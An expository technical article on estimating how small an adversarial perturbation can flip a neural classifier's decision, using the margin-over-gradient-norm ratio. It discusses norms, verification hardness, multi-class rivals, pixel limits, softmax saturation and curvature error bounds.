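# Estimating the smallest adversarial perturbation from a classifier's margin and input gradient

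## The smallest change that flips a decision

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, and an adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that makes the classifier sort it differently. Neural networks are prone to this and can move an image from one class to another after a change that a person wouldn't see. The size of the smallest such change varies from input to input and measures how fragile a single decision is, but calculating it exactly takes too much computation for most neural networks. A common shortcut uses two quantities that are easy to compute. It divides how far the classifier's scores are from a tie by how fast the scores change with the input.

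### Scores, margin and boundary

For example, a network might recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale images. Each image has 784 pixels with values between 0 and 1. The network turns these values into ten raw scores, called logits, one per digit, and predicts the digit with the highest score. A last step, softmax, converts the logits into probabilities without changing their order.

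Suppose an image has a logit of 9.1 for "7", 6.4 for "1" and lower values for the other eight digits. The margin, m(x), is the predicted class's score minus a rival class's score, so the margin against "1" is 2.7. Because "1" is the runner-up, this is also the logit margin, the gap between the two highest logits.

A content detector such as a spam filter usually compares one score with a threshold. *Evading Classifiers in Discrete Domains with Provable Optimality Guarantees* (Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues, 2018) describes detectors of this form, whose threshold often comes from a required confidence level. If the filter should flag a message only above 90% confidence, and a logistic function converts scores to confidence, the threshold is ln 9, or about 2.2. A message that scores 3.7 then has a margin of 1.5. Messages that the filter lets through have negative margins, and only the absolute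 value of those margins matters.

The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the margin is zero. Around the image of the 7, it has a piece for each rival digit, and the nearest piece may belong to a digit other than the runner-up. For example, if the margin against "9" is larger than the margin against the runner-up but falls more steeply as the pixels change, the boundary with "9" may be closer.

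A margin alone does not measure the distance to the decision boundary, because multiplying every logit by ten also multiplies every margin by ten without changing any decision or moving the boundary.

### The minimal distance

The minimal distance d(x) is the size of the smallest perturbation δ that changes the decision at x:

$$d(x) = \min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{such that the decision at } x+\delta \text{ differs from the decision at } x.$$

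Equivalently, it is the largest radius around x within which the decision stays the same. Strictly, the minimum is an infimum, since a point exactly on the boundary is a tie. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, give both definitions and call it the input space margin. Kulynych and colleagues call it the minimal adversarial cost, and *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) calls it the margin, which can be confused with the score difference.

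Definitions also vary. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) requires the perturbed image to keep its pixels in the valid range and measures distance against the true label, so an image that the model already gets wrong has distance zero. For correctly classified images, using the true label or the predicted label gives the same distance.

The subscript p names the norm, the rule for measuring the size of a change. The 1-norm adds up the absolute changes of all coordinates. The 2-norm is ordinary Euclidean length, and the infinity-norm is the largest change to any one coordinate. Two ways of altering an MNIST image show how much depends on the choice:

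| Change | 1-norm | 2-norm | infinity-norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 784 pixels by 0.01 each | 7.84 | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| One pixel by 1, from black to white | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The faint change to the whole image is a hundred times smaller than the flip of a single pixel in the infinity-norm, but almost eight times larger in the 1-norm. A value of d(x) therefore means little unless the norm is stated. Robustness in one norm also does not necessarily carry over to another. Scionis and colleagues warn that a model that withstands changes spread over the whole input may be substantially weaker against changes to a few coordinates. For some inputs, no p-norm is a good measure of the size of a change. Kulynych and colleagues give the example of malware, where a small edit to the file can stop the program from running.

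### What the input gradient adds

The input gradient of the margin, written ∇m(x), is a list with one number per input coordinate. Each number is the rate at which the margin changes when that coordinate rises and the others stay fixed. Backpropagation, the procedure that also supplies gradients for training, computes the whole list in one backward pass through the network. A first-order Taylor expansion then predicts the margin after a small change δ by assuming that these rates stay constant:

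$$m(x+\delta) \approx m(x) + \nabla m(x)\cdot\delta.$$

The dot means multiplying each coordinate's change by its rate and adding the results. Because the results add up, a faint perturbation can lower the margin a lot. Suppose all 784 rates have size 0.5, and each pixel moves by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the margin. Each pixel lowers the margin by only 0.005, but together they lower it by 3.92, more than the margin of 2.7 in the example above.

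*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) gives the general version for the training loss. To first order, the worst perturbation of size ε raises the loss by ε times the size of the gradient, measured in the dual of the norm used for the perturbation. The lemma covers only this first-order effect, but in the paper's experiments the first-order term seemed to dominate the rest.

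The expansion replaces the curved boundary with a hyperplane, and the distance from a point to a hyperplane has a simple formula. *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (2018) uses this formula to obtain the first-order estimate in the 2-norm, which is the margin divided by the length of its gradient. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how far the flat approximation holds. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) notes that the nearest point on the hyperplane it uses lies on the real boundary only if the approximation is valid in a large enough neighbourhood.

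### Why exact computation is hard

Many networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If we knew which units were active, the network would reduce to a linear function plus a constant, and standard linear programming could find the smallest change that flips the decision, measured in the 1-norm or the infinity-norm. But units switch on and off as the input changes, so a naive search over n units may have to try 2ⁿ combinations.

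Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, claimed that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that meets given linear constraints on its inputs and outputs. No known algorithm solves NP-complete problems quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

The proof builds a network from a logic puzzle called 3-SAT, which is to find true/false values that satisfy every clause in a list, where each clause is three terms joined by "or". A single ReLU can compute the "or" of three values q₁, q₂ and q₃ that are each 0 or 1, as 1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃). This equals 0 if all three are 0, and 1 otherwise. Subtracting a value from 1 gives "not". The last layer adds up the clauses, so with n clauses the output can reach n exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A fast method for determining which outputs a network can reach would therefore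 also solve 3-SAT quickly.

The original proof by Katz and colleagues had gaps, which Sälzer and Lange (2022) repaired in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*. To show that the problem is in NP, Katz and colleagues guess an input and check it, but they don't show that a short enough input exists. The NP-hardness proof has to force real-valued inputs to be near 0 or 1, but the sub-network meant to do this also allows 0.5. The conclusion still holds, and Sälzer and Lange strengthen it by showing that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

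*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) notes that deciding whether any perturbation within a given infinity-norm radius flips the decision is also NP-hard. Anyone who could compute d(x) quickly could answer that question by comparing d(x) with the radius.

Approximating the smallest perturbation is also hard in the worst case. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proved in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a lower bound on the 1-norm distance within a factor of roughly ln n, where n is the number of neurons. This factor is about 9 for ten thousand neurons.

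These results concern the worst possible network, and a particular network may be easier. Katz and colleagues tested their verifier, Reluplex, on a prototype network for aircraft collision avoidance with five inputs and 300 ReLUs. For one input, it took 6 seconds to prove that no flip existed within 0.01, and 14,560 seconds, about four hours, to prove the same within 0.1. Such a verifier determines only whether a flip exists within a given radius, so finding d(x) requires a binary search over radii.

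Verifiers have improved a great deal since, but the procedure is still in use. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) reuse what earlier queries have ruled out, for a speed-up of at most 1.9 times over starting afresh. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* still describes difficult properties as often infeasible to verify within reasonable computing budgets.

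### Upper bounds, lower bounds and estimates

Since d(x) itself is rarely available, papers report other numbers in its place, and these differ in what they prove.

An attack searches for a perturbed input that changes the decision. If it finds one at distance 0.05, then d(x) is at most 0.05, so every successful attack gives an upper bound, whatever search method it used. A failed attack proves nothing about d(x), since the search may have missed an input that flips the decision. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* concludes from earlier work that the boundary is close in only a few directions and further away in most, so random trials are a poor way to find it.

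An attack's overshoot can be measured only where the true minimum distance is known. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) trained an MNIST network with fewer than 100 hidden neurons, took ten images and searched for the nearest input that the network would assign to each of the nine other digits. They compared a strong gradient-based attack with Reluplex, which located the true minimum to within 0.001. In the infinity-norm, the attack's distances were on average about 12% too large, and in many cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the attack's result. The attack overshot because gradient descent had settled in a local minimum. Even on this small network, Reluplex finished only 38 of the 90 searches, so the 12% average covers only the cases that were easy enough to solve.

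A certificate is a proof that no perturbation below some size changes the decision, so that size is a lower bound on the smallest perturbation that does. Zero is always a valid lower bound, so the hard part is proving one large enough to be useful. On small networks, Weng and colleagues certified bounds that were a third to a half of the exact distance, and computed them more than 10,000 times faster than Reluplex could compute the exact distance.

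The first-order estimate can be larger or smaller than the smallest perturbation that flips the decision. For example, an input with a single coordinate might have a margin of 1 that initially falls by 1 per unit of change, which gives an estimate of 1. If the margin after a change t is 1 − t − t², it falls faster as t grows and reaches zero at 0.62, so the estimate is too large. If the margin is 1 − t + t²/5, its decline slows and it reaches zero at 1.38, so the estimate is too small. Both cases have the same margin and gradient at the starting point, so those two values don't determine the direction of the error.

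CLEVER is a robustness score that uses sampled gradients and extreme value theory to estimate a lower bound on d(x). Weng and colleagues found the score close to the true distance where they could check. But *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) states that it is not a certified lower bound, so a particular score may exceed d(x).

The difference between a lower bound and an estimate that may overshoot matters when another method relies on the number. Kulynych and colleagues look for the lowest-cost sequence of edits that gets an input past a detector. They use A*, a search algorithm guided by a guess at the remaining cost. The result is guaranteed to have the lowest cost only if the guess never exceeds the true remaining cost. A lower bound meets this condition, but an estimate that may overshoot would void the guarantee.

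### Uses of the minimal distance

An estimate of the distance to the decision boundary can identify brittle inputs while a system is running, so that an operator can treat those decisions with more caution. Ngnawé and colleagues argue that attacking every new input is too slow for this. They also point out that the distance separates inputs usefully only in models trained for robustness, because in an ordinary model practically every input lies close to the boundary. An estimate that is always too large by the same factor still ranks inputs within one model correctly.

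Comparing models is harder because the factor may differ between them. The usual measure is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly under every perturbation up to a fixed size. Scionis and colleagues prefer to plot this share against the size, because the curves of two models can cross. When they varied the size on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, 17 defences moved by at least five places in the 2-norm ranking.

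Attacks strong enough for such comparisons take a lot of computation. AutoAttack, a widely used set of four attacks, needed up to 7,566 forward and backward passes in the tests by Scionis and colleagues. A quick estimate can show which inputs are likely to need a long search, because those far from the boundary or almost on it rarely do. Ngnawé and colleagues used the logit margin similarly, and could accurately estimate a model's robust accuracy by attacking only a small part of the test set.

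Training can also use the first-order estimate of this distance. The estimate is a formula in the network's outputs and gradients, so a training procedure can reward larger values or penalise large input gradients. *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* and *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* both take this approach. In the second paper's experiments, a simple gradient penalty helped even against attacks that recompute the gradient at every step.

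## Computing the estimate

### The exact distance for a linear classifier

For a linear classifier, dividing the margin by the size of its gradient gives the exact distance to the decision boundary. The margin of such a classifier is a weighted sum of the input's coordinates plus a constant, m(x) = w·x + b. Its gradient is the weight vector w at every point, and its boundary is a flat hyperplane. A perturbation δ reaches the hyperplane when the change it causes cancels the margin:

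$$w\cdot\delta = -m(x).$$

Hölder's inequality limits how much a perturbation of a given size can change a weighted sum:

$$|w\cdot\delta| \le \|w\|_q\,\|\delta\|_p, \qquad \frac{1}{p}+\frac{1}{q}=1.$$

The q-norm is the dual of the p-norm. If each coordinate can change by at most t, the weighted sum can change by at most t times the sum of the absolute weights, so the dual of the infinity-norm is the 1-norm. If the absolute changes can total at most t, the weighted sum changes most when the whole change goes to the coordinate with the largest absolute weight, so the dual of the 1-norm is the infinity-norm. The 2-norm is its own dual.

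The perturbation has to change the sum by |m(x)|, so its p-norm must be at least |m(x)| divided by the q-norm of w. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, give a perturbation that achieves this minimum. Written for the margin, its i-th coordinate is

$$\delta_i = -\frac{m(x)}{\|w\|_q^q}\,|w_i|^{q-1}\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i).$$

Multiplying each δᵢ by wᵢ and adding up gives −m(x), as required, and the p-norm of δ simplifies to the lower bound. The formula breaks down at p = 1, where q is infinite, but there we can simply change the coordinate with the largest absolute weight. In every case the distance is

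$$d(x) = \frac{|m(x)|}{\|w\|_q}.$$

For example, an input with two coordinates, a and b, might have the margin m = 3a − 4b + 2. At the point (1, 0), the margin is 5 and the weights are 3 and −4.

| Norm of the perturbation | Dual norm of (3, −4) | Distance | Nearest point on the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-norm | √(9 + 16) = 5 | 1.0 | (0.4, 0.8) |
| infinity-norm | 3 + 4 = 7 | 0.714 | (0.286, 0.714) |
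| 1-norm | max(3, 4) = 4 | 1.25 | (1, 1.25) |

In the 2-norm, the smallest perturbation is perpendicular to the boundary, and b changes more than a because its weight is larger. In the infinity-norm, both coordinates change by the same amount, because changing the second by as much as the first doesn't increase the norm. In the 1-norm, only b changes.

The choice of dual norm matters far more for images. Suppose the digit from the MNIST example, with a margin of 2.7, has 784 pixel rates of size 0.5. The gradient then has a 1-norm of 392, a 2-norm of 14 and an infinity-norm of 0.5. The estimated distance is 2.7/392 = 0.0069 in the infinity-norm, 2.7/14 = 0.19 in the 2-norm and 2.7/0.5 = 5.4 in the 1-norm. Using the gradient's infinity-norm to compute the infinity-norm distance would give 5.4, which is 784 times too large.

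### Replacing the weights with a gradient

A neural network has no single weight vector, but its margin has a gradient at x. Putting this gradient in place of w gives the first-order estimate for one rival class:

$$r(x) = \frac{|m(x)|}{\|\nabla m(x)\|_q}.$$

Balda, Behboodi and Mathar (2018), in *On Generation of Adversarial Examples using Convex Programming*, derive this gradient from the network's layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix and then applies an activation function to every unit. A small change in the input passes through the same weight matrices, and each layer multiplies every unit's change by the slope of its activation function, which for a ReLU is 1 if the unit is active and 0 otherwise. The product of these matrices and slopes is the Jacobian, which gives the rate at which each output changes with each input coordinate. So the gradient describes the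 linear function that the network would compute if every activation function kept its current slope.

Balda and colleagues also prove a result that resembles a certificate, but it holds only for a linear approximation of the margin. They conclude that an adversarial perturbation's p-norm must be at least the margin divided by the q-norm of the margin's gradient. Their proof makes the approximation before applying Hölder's inequality, so the real network's decision may flip at a smaller distance, as in the one-coordinate example with margin 1 − t − t².

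If the gradient is zero, the estimate is undefined, because under the linear approximation no small change affects the margin. Balda and colleagues suggest a quadratic or higher-order expansion for perturbations that have no first-order effect. A program that divides by zero may report an infinite distance, but a zero gradient is not evidence that the input is far from the boundary.

Averaging over a batch can also introduce an error when using automatic differentiation. Programs usually process inputs in batches and often average a quantity over the batch before backpropagating it. Averaging the margins of 100 inputs makes each input's gradient 100 times too small and each estimate 100 times too large. Summing the margins instead gives the right gradients, provided the network treats each input independently.

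### Several rival classes

With more than two classes, each rival j has its own margin. Writing z for the logits and y for the predicted class, the estimate is the smallest ratio over all rivals:

$$r(x) = \min_{j\ne y}\frac{z_y(x)-z_j(x)}{\|\nabla z_y(x)-\nabla z_j(x)\|_q}.$$

The formula is still exact for a linear classifier. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe the set of inputs that get the label y as a polyhedron whose faces each border another class. The smallest perturbation that changes the label crosses the nearest face. For a network, the formula approximates the region around x by such a polyhedron.

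The runner-up class does not always have the nearest decision boundary. If the runner-up's margin is 2 and the gradient of that margin has norm 1, its estimated distance is 2. Another class with a margin of 3 and a gradient norm of 6 has an estimated distance of only 0.5, so checking the runner-up alone would make the estimate four times too large. The formula from Balda and colleagues has this problem because it takes the smallest margin before differentiating. Near x, the smallest margin is the runner-up's, so its gradient contains no information about the other classes.

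The computation takes a few steps:

1. Run the network forward on x and record its logits.
2. Backpropagate the predicted class's logit to the input and store the gradient.
3. For each rival, backpropagate its logit, subtract the result from the stored gradient and take the dual norm of the difference.
4. Divide each margin by its norm and keep the smallest ratio.

For K classes, this needs one forward pass and K backward passes. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) also notes that the approximation requires the Jacobian of the logits. Backpropagating each logit difference directly saves one backward pass. The estimate only compares the predicted class with each other class, so the number of backward passes grows with K. For 1,000 classes, this means about 1,000 gradients, rather than one for each of the 499,500 pairs of classes.

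Memory need not grow with the number of classes, because the procedure above only needs the stored gradient, one rival's gradient and the smallest ratio found so far. By comparison, a full Jacobian for a thousand classes takes about 600 megabytes in 32-bit numbers for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values. We could save time by checking only the ten or twenty highest-scoring rivals, but the result may then be larger than the full first-order estimate, and it cannot be smaller.

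*Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* gives a simpler lower bound on the estimate in the 2-norm. It divides the logit margin by √2 times the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian, which is the square root of the sum of all its squared entries. The bound holds because the difference between two gradients is longest when they point in opposite directions, and even then its length is at most √2 times the square root of the sum of their squared lengths. Including the other classes' gradients in the Frobenius norm cannot make the denominator smaller. The Frobenius norm is useful as a single quantity to penalise in training, but the bound applies only to the first-order estimate and may still exceed the real distance.

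The formula must use the predicted class if the aim is to measure how easily the decision changes. The paper on Jacobian regularization uses the correct class and takes absolute values of the logit differences, which gives the same estimate for a correctly classified input. But if the correct class ranks third, the nearest boundary in the formula might be its tie with the fourth class, which has no effect on the decision. *Does simple trump complex?* describes a training loss in which misclassified inputs have negative margins instead, so the loss depends on how far the boundary has to move to correct them.

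Some applications show users several predictions, such as a search engine's first five labels. *Geometry-Inspired Top-k Adversarial Perturbations* (Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets, 2020) presents a method for finding perturbations that push the true class out of the top k. At least k rivals must then overtake the true class, so in the linear approximation the distance is at least the k-th smallest of the ratios. It can be larger, because a change that helps one rival overtake the true class may make it harder for another. If two rivals each have an estimated distance of 1 and their gradients are perpendicular, the perturbation must have a 2-norm of at least √2, or about 1.41, for both to overtake the true class. The method's direction comes from scaling the k gradients to equal length and adding them. In this example, its formula also gives 1.41.

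### Units and pixel limits

The estimate is in the same units as the input used to compute the gradient. Image classifiers commonly normalise pixels by subtracting an average and dividing by a standard deviation. If pixels range from 0 to 1 and the standard deviation is 0.25, a pixel change of 0.1 becomes a change of 0.4 after normalisation. The gradient with respect to the normalised pixels is a quarter as large as the gradient with respect to the original pixels, so the estimate is four times larger. Multiplying it by 0.25 converts it to pixel units, so that it can be compared with a perturbation limit in those units.

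This conversion fails when the colour channels have different standard deviations, because no single factor then relates the two distances. Making normalisation the first layer of the network and taking the gradient with respect to the original pixels avoids this problem. Dividing each entry of the gradient with respect to the normalised input by its channel's standard deviation gives the same result.

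When input features measure different kinds of quantities, the estimate depends on the units chosen for them. Suppose b in the two-coordinate example is a length in centimetres. Converting it to millimetres makes its value ten times larger, so the margin becomes 3a − 0.4b + 2. The classifier's decisions don't change, but the 2-norm of the gradient falls from 5 to 3.03 and the distance rises from 1.0 to 1.65. Both calculations are correct, but the first treats one unit of a as equivalent to a centimetre of b, and the second treats it as equivalent to a millimetre.

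A weighted norm makes this choice explicit. Let sᵢ be the change in coordinate i that should count as one unit, such as its typical measurement error. The estimate in the weighted 2-norm is

$$r_s(x) = \frac{|m(x)|}{\sqrt{\sum_i s_i^2\left(\partial m/\partial x_i\right)^2}}.$$

This is a special case of the formula that Rydell, Torres and Larsson give for fitting geometric models to measurements in *Revisiting Sampson Approximations for Geometric Estimation Problems* (2024). Their version uses a covariance matrix, so it also allows for correlated measurement errors.

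The estimate also ignores the range of valid inputs. If a and b are pixels between 0 and 1, the table's nearest point in the 1-norm, (1, 1.25), is not a valid image. The smallest valid change raises b to 1, which lowers the margin by 4, and then lowers a by 1/3, which removes the remaining 1. The distance rises from 1.25 to 1.33. The points for the other two norms are valid, so their distances stay the same.

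For a linear margin we can calculate the distance with pixel limits almost as easily as without them. First work out how far each pixel can move in the direction that lowers the margin. Then:

- In the infinity-norm, move every pixel by the same amount t, stopping any pixel that reaches its limit. Raise t until the margin is zero.
- In the 2-norm, move each pixel in proportion to the size of its rate, again stopping at the limits, and raise the common factor until the margin is zero.
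- In the 1-norm, start with the pixel that has the largest rate and move it as far as necessary or possible, then go on to the next largest.

If the margin is still positive when every pixel has reached its limit, no valid image lies on the linear boundary.

Pixel limits can make a large difference for MNIST because many pixels are already fully black and cannot become darker. If half of the gradient's 1-norm comes from pixels that can't move in the required direction, the infinity-norm distance in the linear approximation at least doubles. Limits can only increase the distance, so the plain ratio is still a valid lower bound for a linear classifier. For a network, the plain ratio may be too large to be a lower bound, even without pixel limits.

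Pixels in images with 8 bits per channel change in steps of 1/255, or about 0.0039. In the example with 784 equal rates, the estimate of 0.0069 is between one and two steps. An attacker who must save the image in this format would have to change some pixels by two steps, or 0.0078.

### Which score to linearise

We could apply the same calculation to the logits, the softmax probabilities or the training loss. All three can describe the same decision boundary, but they give different estimates at points away from it.

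Multiplying the logits by a positive constant scales the margin and its gradient by the same factor, so it changes the raw margin but not the ratio.

A nonlinear transformation does not cancel. Suppose we replace the margin m with an increasing function φ(m). By the chain rule, the gradient of the new score is φ′(m) times the gradient of the old one, where φ′ is the slope of φ. The boundary is at φ(0), so the ratio becomes

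$$\frac{|\varphi(m)-\varphi(0)|}{\varphi'(m)\,\|\nabla m\|_q}.$$

This equals the original ratio only if the average slope between 0 and m is the same as the slope at m, as it is for a straight line. The logistic function, which converts a logit into a probability, is steep near a probability of one half and almost flat near 0 and 1. For a confident prediction, the slope at m is far below the average slope between m and the boundary, so the ratio is too large.

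A logistic classifier whose logit is linear in the input shows how large the error can be. If the logit's gradient has norm 1 and the threshold is a probability of one half, the true distance equals the logit. Linearising the probability gives the hyperbolic sine of the logit, (eᵐ − e⁻ᵐ)/2, which grows exponentially. The cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the predicted class's probability, and on the boundary it equals ln 2, or 0.693. Linearising the loss gives even larger values:

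| Logit and true distance | Estimate from the probability | Estimate from the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 74 | 103 |
| 10 | about 11,000 | about 15,300 |

At a logit of 0.5, the probability version is only 4% too large, because the logistic function is nearly linear near the boundary. At a logit of 5, it is almost 15 times as large as it should be. The method could therefore look accurate when checked on inputs near the boundary but be badly wrong on confident predictions.

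The threshold can differ from one half, as in the spam filter described earlier, which flags messages above 90% confidence. A message with a score of 3.7 then has a margin of about 1.5. If the score is linear with a gradient of norm 1, the distance is also about 1.5. Linearising the probability against the threshold of 0.9 gives 3.2, more than double the actual distance.

Balda and colleagues define each output as the probability of a class, so their formula uses probabilities. With two classes, the difference between the probabilities has the same hyperbolic-sine error as in the table. Their proof is correct for the linear approximation of this difference, but that approximation is much worse than one based on logits. Tursynbek and colleagues and the paper on Jacobian regularization linearise differences between logits instead.

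With K > 2 classes, the cross-entropy loss also has no fixed value at which the decision changes. When the predicted class ties with a rival, its probability can be anywhere from 1/2 to 1/K, depending on how much probability the remaining classes have. With ten classes, the loss on the boundary can therefore be anywhere from 0.69 to 2.30, so the numerator of the ratio has no single correct value.

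The gradient of this loss also mixes the rivals together:

$$\nabla(-\ln p_y) = \sum_{j\ne y} p_j\,(\nabla z_j - \nabla z_y).$$

The loss gradient weights each rival's contribution by its probability pⱼ, which does not measure the rival's distance. In the earlier example with margins of 2 and 3, the runner-up gets e (about 2.7) times the weight of the other class, even though the other class is nearer to the input. The contributions may also partly cancel. The gradient's direction can still be useful to an attack that tries several steps, but dividing a loss by the gradient's length does not give the distance to any particular rival.

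If a program returns only probabilities, we can often recover the logit margin from them. The difference between the logarithms of two softmax probabilities equals the difference between their logits, because softmax divides the exponentials of both logits by the same total. For a single logistic probability p, the logit is ln(p/(1 − p)). These formulas need sufficiently precise probabilities, and they fail if the computer has rounded one to exactly 0 or 1.

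Logits are the last values before a function that is known to flatten, and in a ReLU network they are linear in the input wherever the pattern of active units stays the same. They may not be the best score for every network. If their gradient changes sharply between the input and the decision boundary, the logit estimate will also be wrong.

### Softmax saturation and defensive distillation

In defensive distillation, a defence that Papernot and colleagues proposed in 2016, softmax flattens so much that its gradients vanish. The paper on Jacobian regularization describes the method as training two networks, the second of which learns to reproduce the first one's outputs across all classes.

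Both networks train with a high temperature T, the number by which softmax divides every logit before calculating the probabilities. A high temperature makes the probabilities more even, so the second network also learns how plausible the other classes are. After training, the user sets T back to 1.

This last step greatly increases the network's confidence. To produce a given set of probabilities at T = 100, the network needs logits 100 times larger than at T = 1. A logit margin that would have been 5 at T = 1 is therefore 500, and once T returns to 1, the rival's probability is around e⁻⁵⁰⁰, or about 10⁻²¹⁷. The smallest positive number in the usual 32-bit format is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the probability rounds to zero. The gradients of the probability and of the cross-entropy loss then also round to zero, and an attack that follows them has no direction to move in.

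Yet the boundary may be just as close as before. Carlini and Wagner showed in 2017 that attacks based on differences between logits still found small adversarial perturbations for distilled networks. Distillation had mainly blocked attacks that differentiated through the softmax.

If distillation multiplies every logit by 100, the logit margin and its gradient both grow by that factor, so the first-order estimate from the margin stays the same. The first-order estimate from the probability, however, grows to about 10²¹⁴ times the true distance in exact arithmetic, and a 32-bit program would divide by zero.

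A large estimate computed from probabilities or losses may reflect error caused by softmax, so researchers should check the logits before treating it as evidence of robustness. Using logits removes only that error, and gradients can also vanish or be misleading for reasons inside the network.

### Distance in feature space

The last layer of most classifiers is linear. The layers before it convert the input x into a list of features h(x), and the last layer calculates each logit as a weighted sum of these features plus a constant. Considered as a function of the features alone, the margin is linear, so the ratio is exact. Ngnawé and colleagues give the distance from the features to the boundary between the predicted class y and a rival j as

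$$\frac{z_y(x)-z_j(x)}{\|w_y-w_j\|_q},$$

where w_y and w_j are the last-layer weights of the two classes. This takes no backward pass at all, because the denominators depend only on the weights and a program can calculate them once for every pair of classes.

The logit margin alone ranks inputs in the same order as their feature-space distance to the decision boundary if the weight differences between all pairs of classes have equal norm. Ngnawé and colleagues call such classifiers equidistant. Otherwise, the boundary with the runner-up class may be farther away than the boundary with another class. Dividing each logit difference by the norm of the corresponding weight difference corrects for this and takes almost no computation.

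But this distance measures changes to the features, and an attacker changes the input. The same feature-space distance can correspond to very different input changes, depending on the layers in between. Suppose the features of an image are at distance 2 from the boundary. If changing the pixels by 0.01 can move the features towards the boundary by 0.02, and the layers continue to respond at the same rate, the attacker has to change the pixels by 1. If the same pixel change can move the features by 2, the attacker has to change the pixels by only 0.01.

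By the chain rule, the input gradient of the margin at x is the transposed Jacobian of h times the difference between the class weights, so it includes the response of all the earlier layers at that point. Dividing the margin by the norm of this gradient gives the estimate in input space. This requires a backward pass and assumes that the response stays constant as the input moves away from x.

The nearest boundary point in feature space may also be one that no input can produce. For example, features that come out of a ReLU can't be negative, but the formula allows perturbations that make them negative. The features of valid images are restricted further, and no simple formula describes these restrictions.

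Limiting how strongly the earlier layers can amplify a change does not make feature-space distances a reliable ranking, because an input far from the boundary can still have features close to it. Ngnawé and colleagues show this by comparing two inputs. Suppose the layers never amplify a change, and the inputs lie at distances 1 and 2 from the boundary in input space. Moving each input to the boundary also moves its features to the boundary, so the feature-space distances are at most 1 and 2. But they could be 0.9 and 0.1, which reverses the order.

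Feature-space distance may be useful for ranking a particular model's inputs if experiments show that it rises with input-space distance. Comparing it with a limit on pixel changes, such as 8/255, requires measuring how the features change with the input.

### Origins in curve fitting

The ratio was used in curve fitting before adversarial examples were studied. Fitting an ellipse or other curve to a set of points requires the distance from each point to the curve, which often has no simple formula. If the curve consists of the points where a function C is zero, the linear approximation estimates this distance as |C| divided by the length of C's gradient. This is the 2-norm estimate with C in place of the margin.

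Rydell and colleagues credit the idea to Sampson, who used it in 1982 for conic sections such as ellipses, and note that Taubin later derived it independently. Taubin's 1991 article, *Estimation of Planar Curves, Surfaces, and Nonplanar Space Curves*, also covers surfaces and curves in three dimensions, with applications to recognising and locating objects. In computer vision, the approximation is known as the Sampson error and is often used to test whether points in two photographs could show the same physical point. Computing the exact distance for this test requires finding the roots of a sixth-degree polynomial, but Rydell and colleagues report that the approximation is usually very close.

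Their example of an ellipse, x² + 2y² = 4, also shows how the estimate depends on the starting point. The ellipse crosses the horizontal axis at x = 2, and the points (2.5, 0) and (1.5, 0) are both 0.5 away from it. The ratio gives 0.45 for the first point, which is outside the ellipse, and 0.58 for the second, which is inside. Near the centre the gradient almost vanishes, so at (0.1, 0) the ratio gives about 20, although the ellipse is only 1.4 away.

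Fisher (2000), in *Approximated Euclidean Distance*, advises users of Taubin's method to shift the data so that the points surround the origin, then delete any points near it, because they are critical points, where the gradient vanishes. Someone fitting a curve can leave out a few points and still get a good fit, but someone estimating the robustness of a single decision can't discard the input and has to recognise that the estimate has failed.

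*Boundary-Aware Quantization* (Kiselev, 2026) applies the ratio to quantization, which stores a network's weights with fewer bits to save memory and computation. The paper uses the ratio to estimate how far each input is from the boundary between its two highest-scoring classes. It also estimates how far quantization moves this boundary, by dividing the change in the logit margin by the same gradient norm. A given change in the margin therefore moves the boundary further where the gradient is small.

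Kiselev recommends comparing how far quantization shifts the boundary with the input's distance from it, as a warning that the decision may change. For a single input, the gradient norm cancels, so the ratio is the change in the logit margin divided by the original margin, which takes two forward passes to calculate. The gradient still matters in his rule for choosing the number of bits, which compares the median shift across many inputs with their median distance.

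The experiments show why the distance matters in addition to overall accuracy. On CIFAR-10, storing the weights with 6 bits lowered accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points, but changed 5.3% of the decisions on test images and 24.5% of those on images with low margins. The method computes the distance only to the boundary with the runner-up class, so it can miss a nearer boundary with another class.

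## Bounding the error of the estimate

The first-order estimate assumes that the margin's gradient stays the same up to the decision boundary. If we can bound how much the gradient changes along the way, we can also bound the error.

### Upper and lower bounds from curvature

Let g be the 2-norm of the margin's gradient at x. The curvature bound M is an upper limit on how fast this gradient changes per unit of Euclidean distance. After a move of length s in any direction, the gradient differs from its value at x by a vector of length at most Ms. The rate at which the margin changes along the path therefore also differs from its initial value by at most Ms. Adding up these differences over a move of length t gives at most Mt²/2, so for every unit vector u

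$$\left|m(x+tu)-m(x)-t\,\nabla m(x)\cdot u\right|\le \tfrac{1}{2}Mt^2.$$

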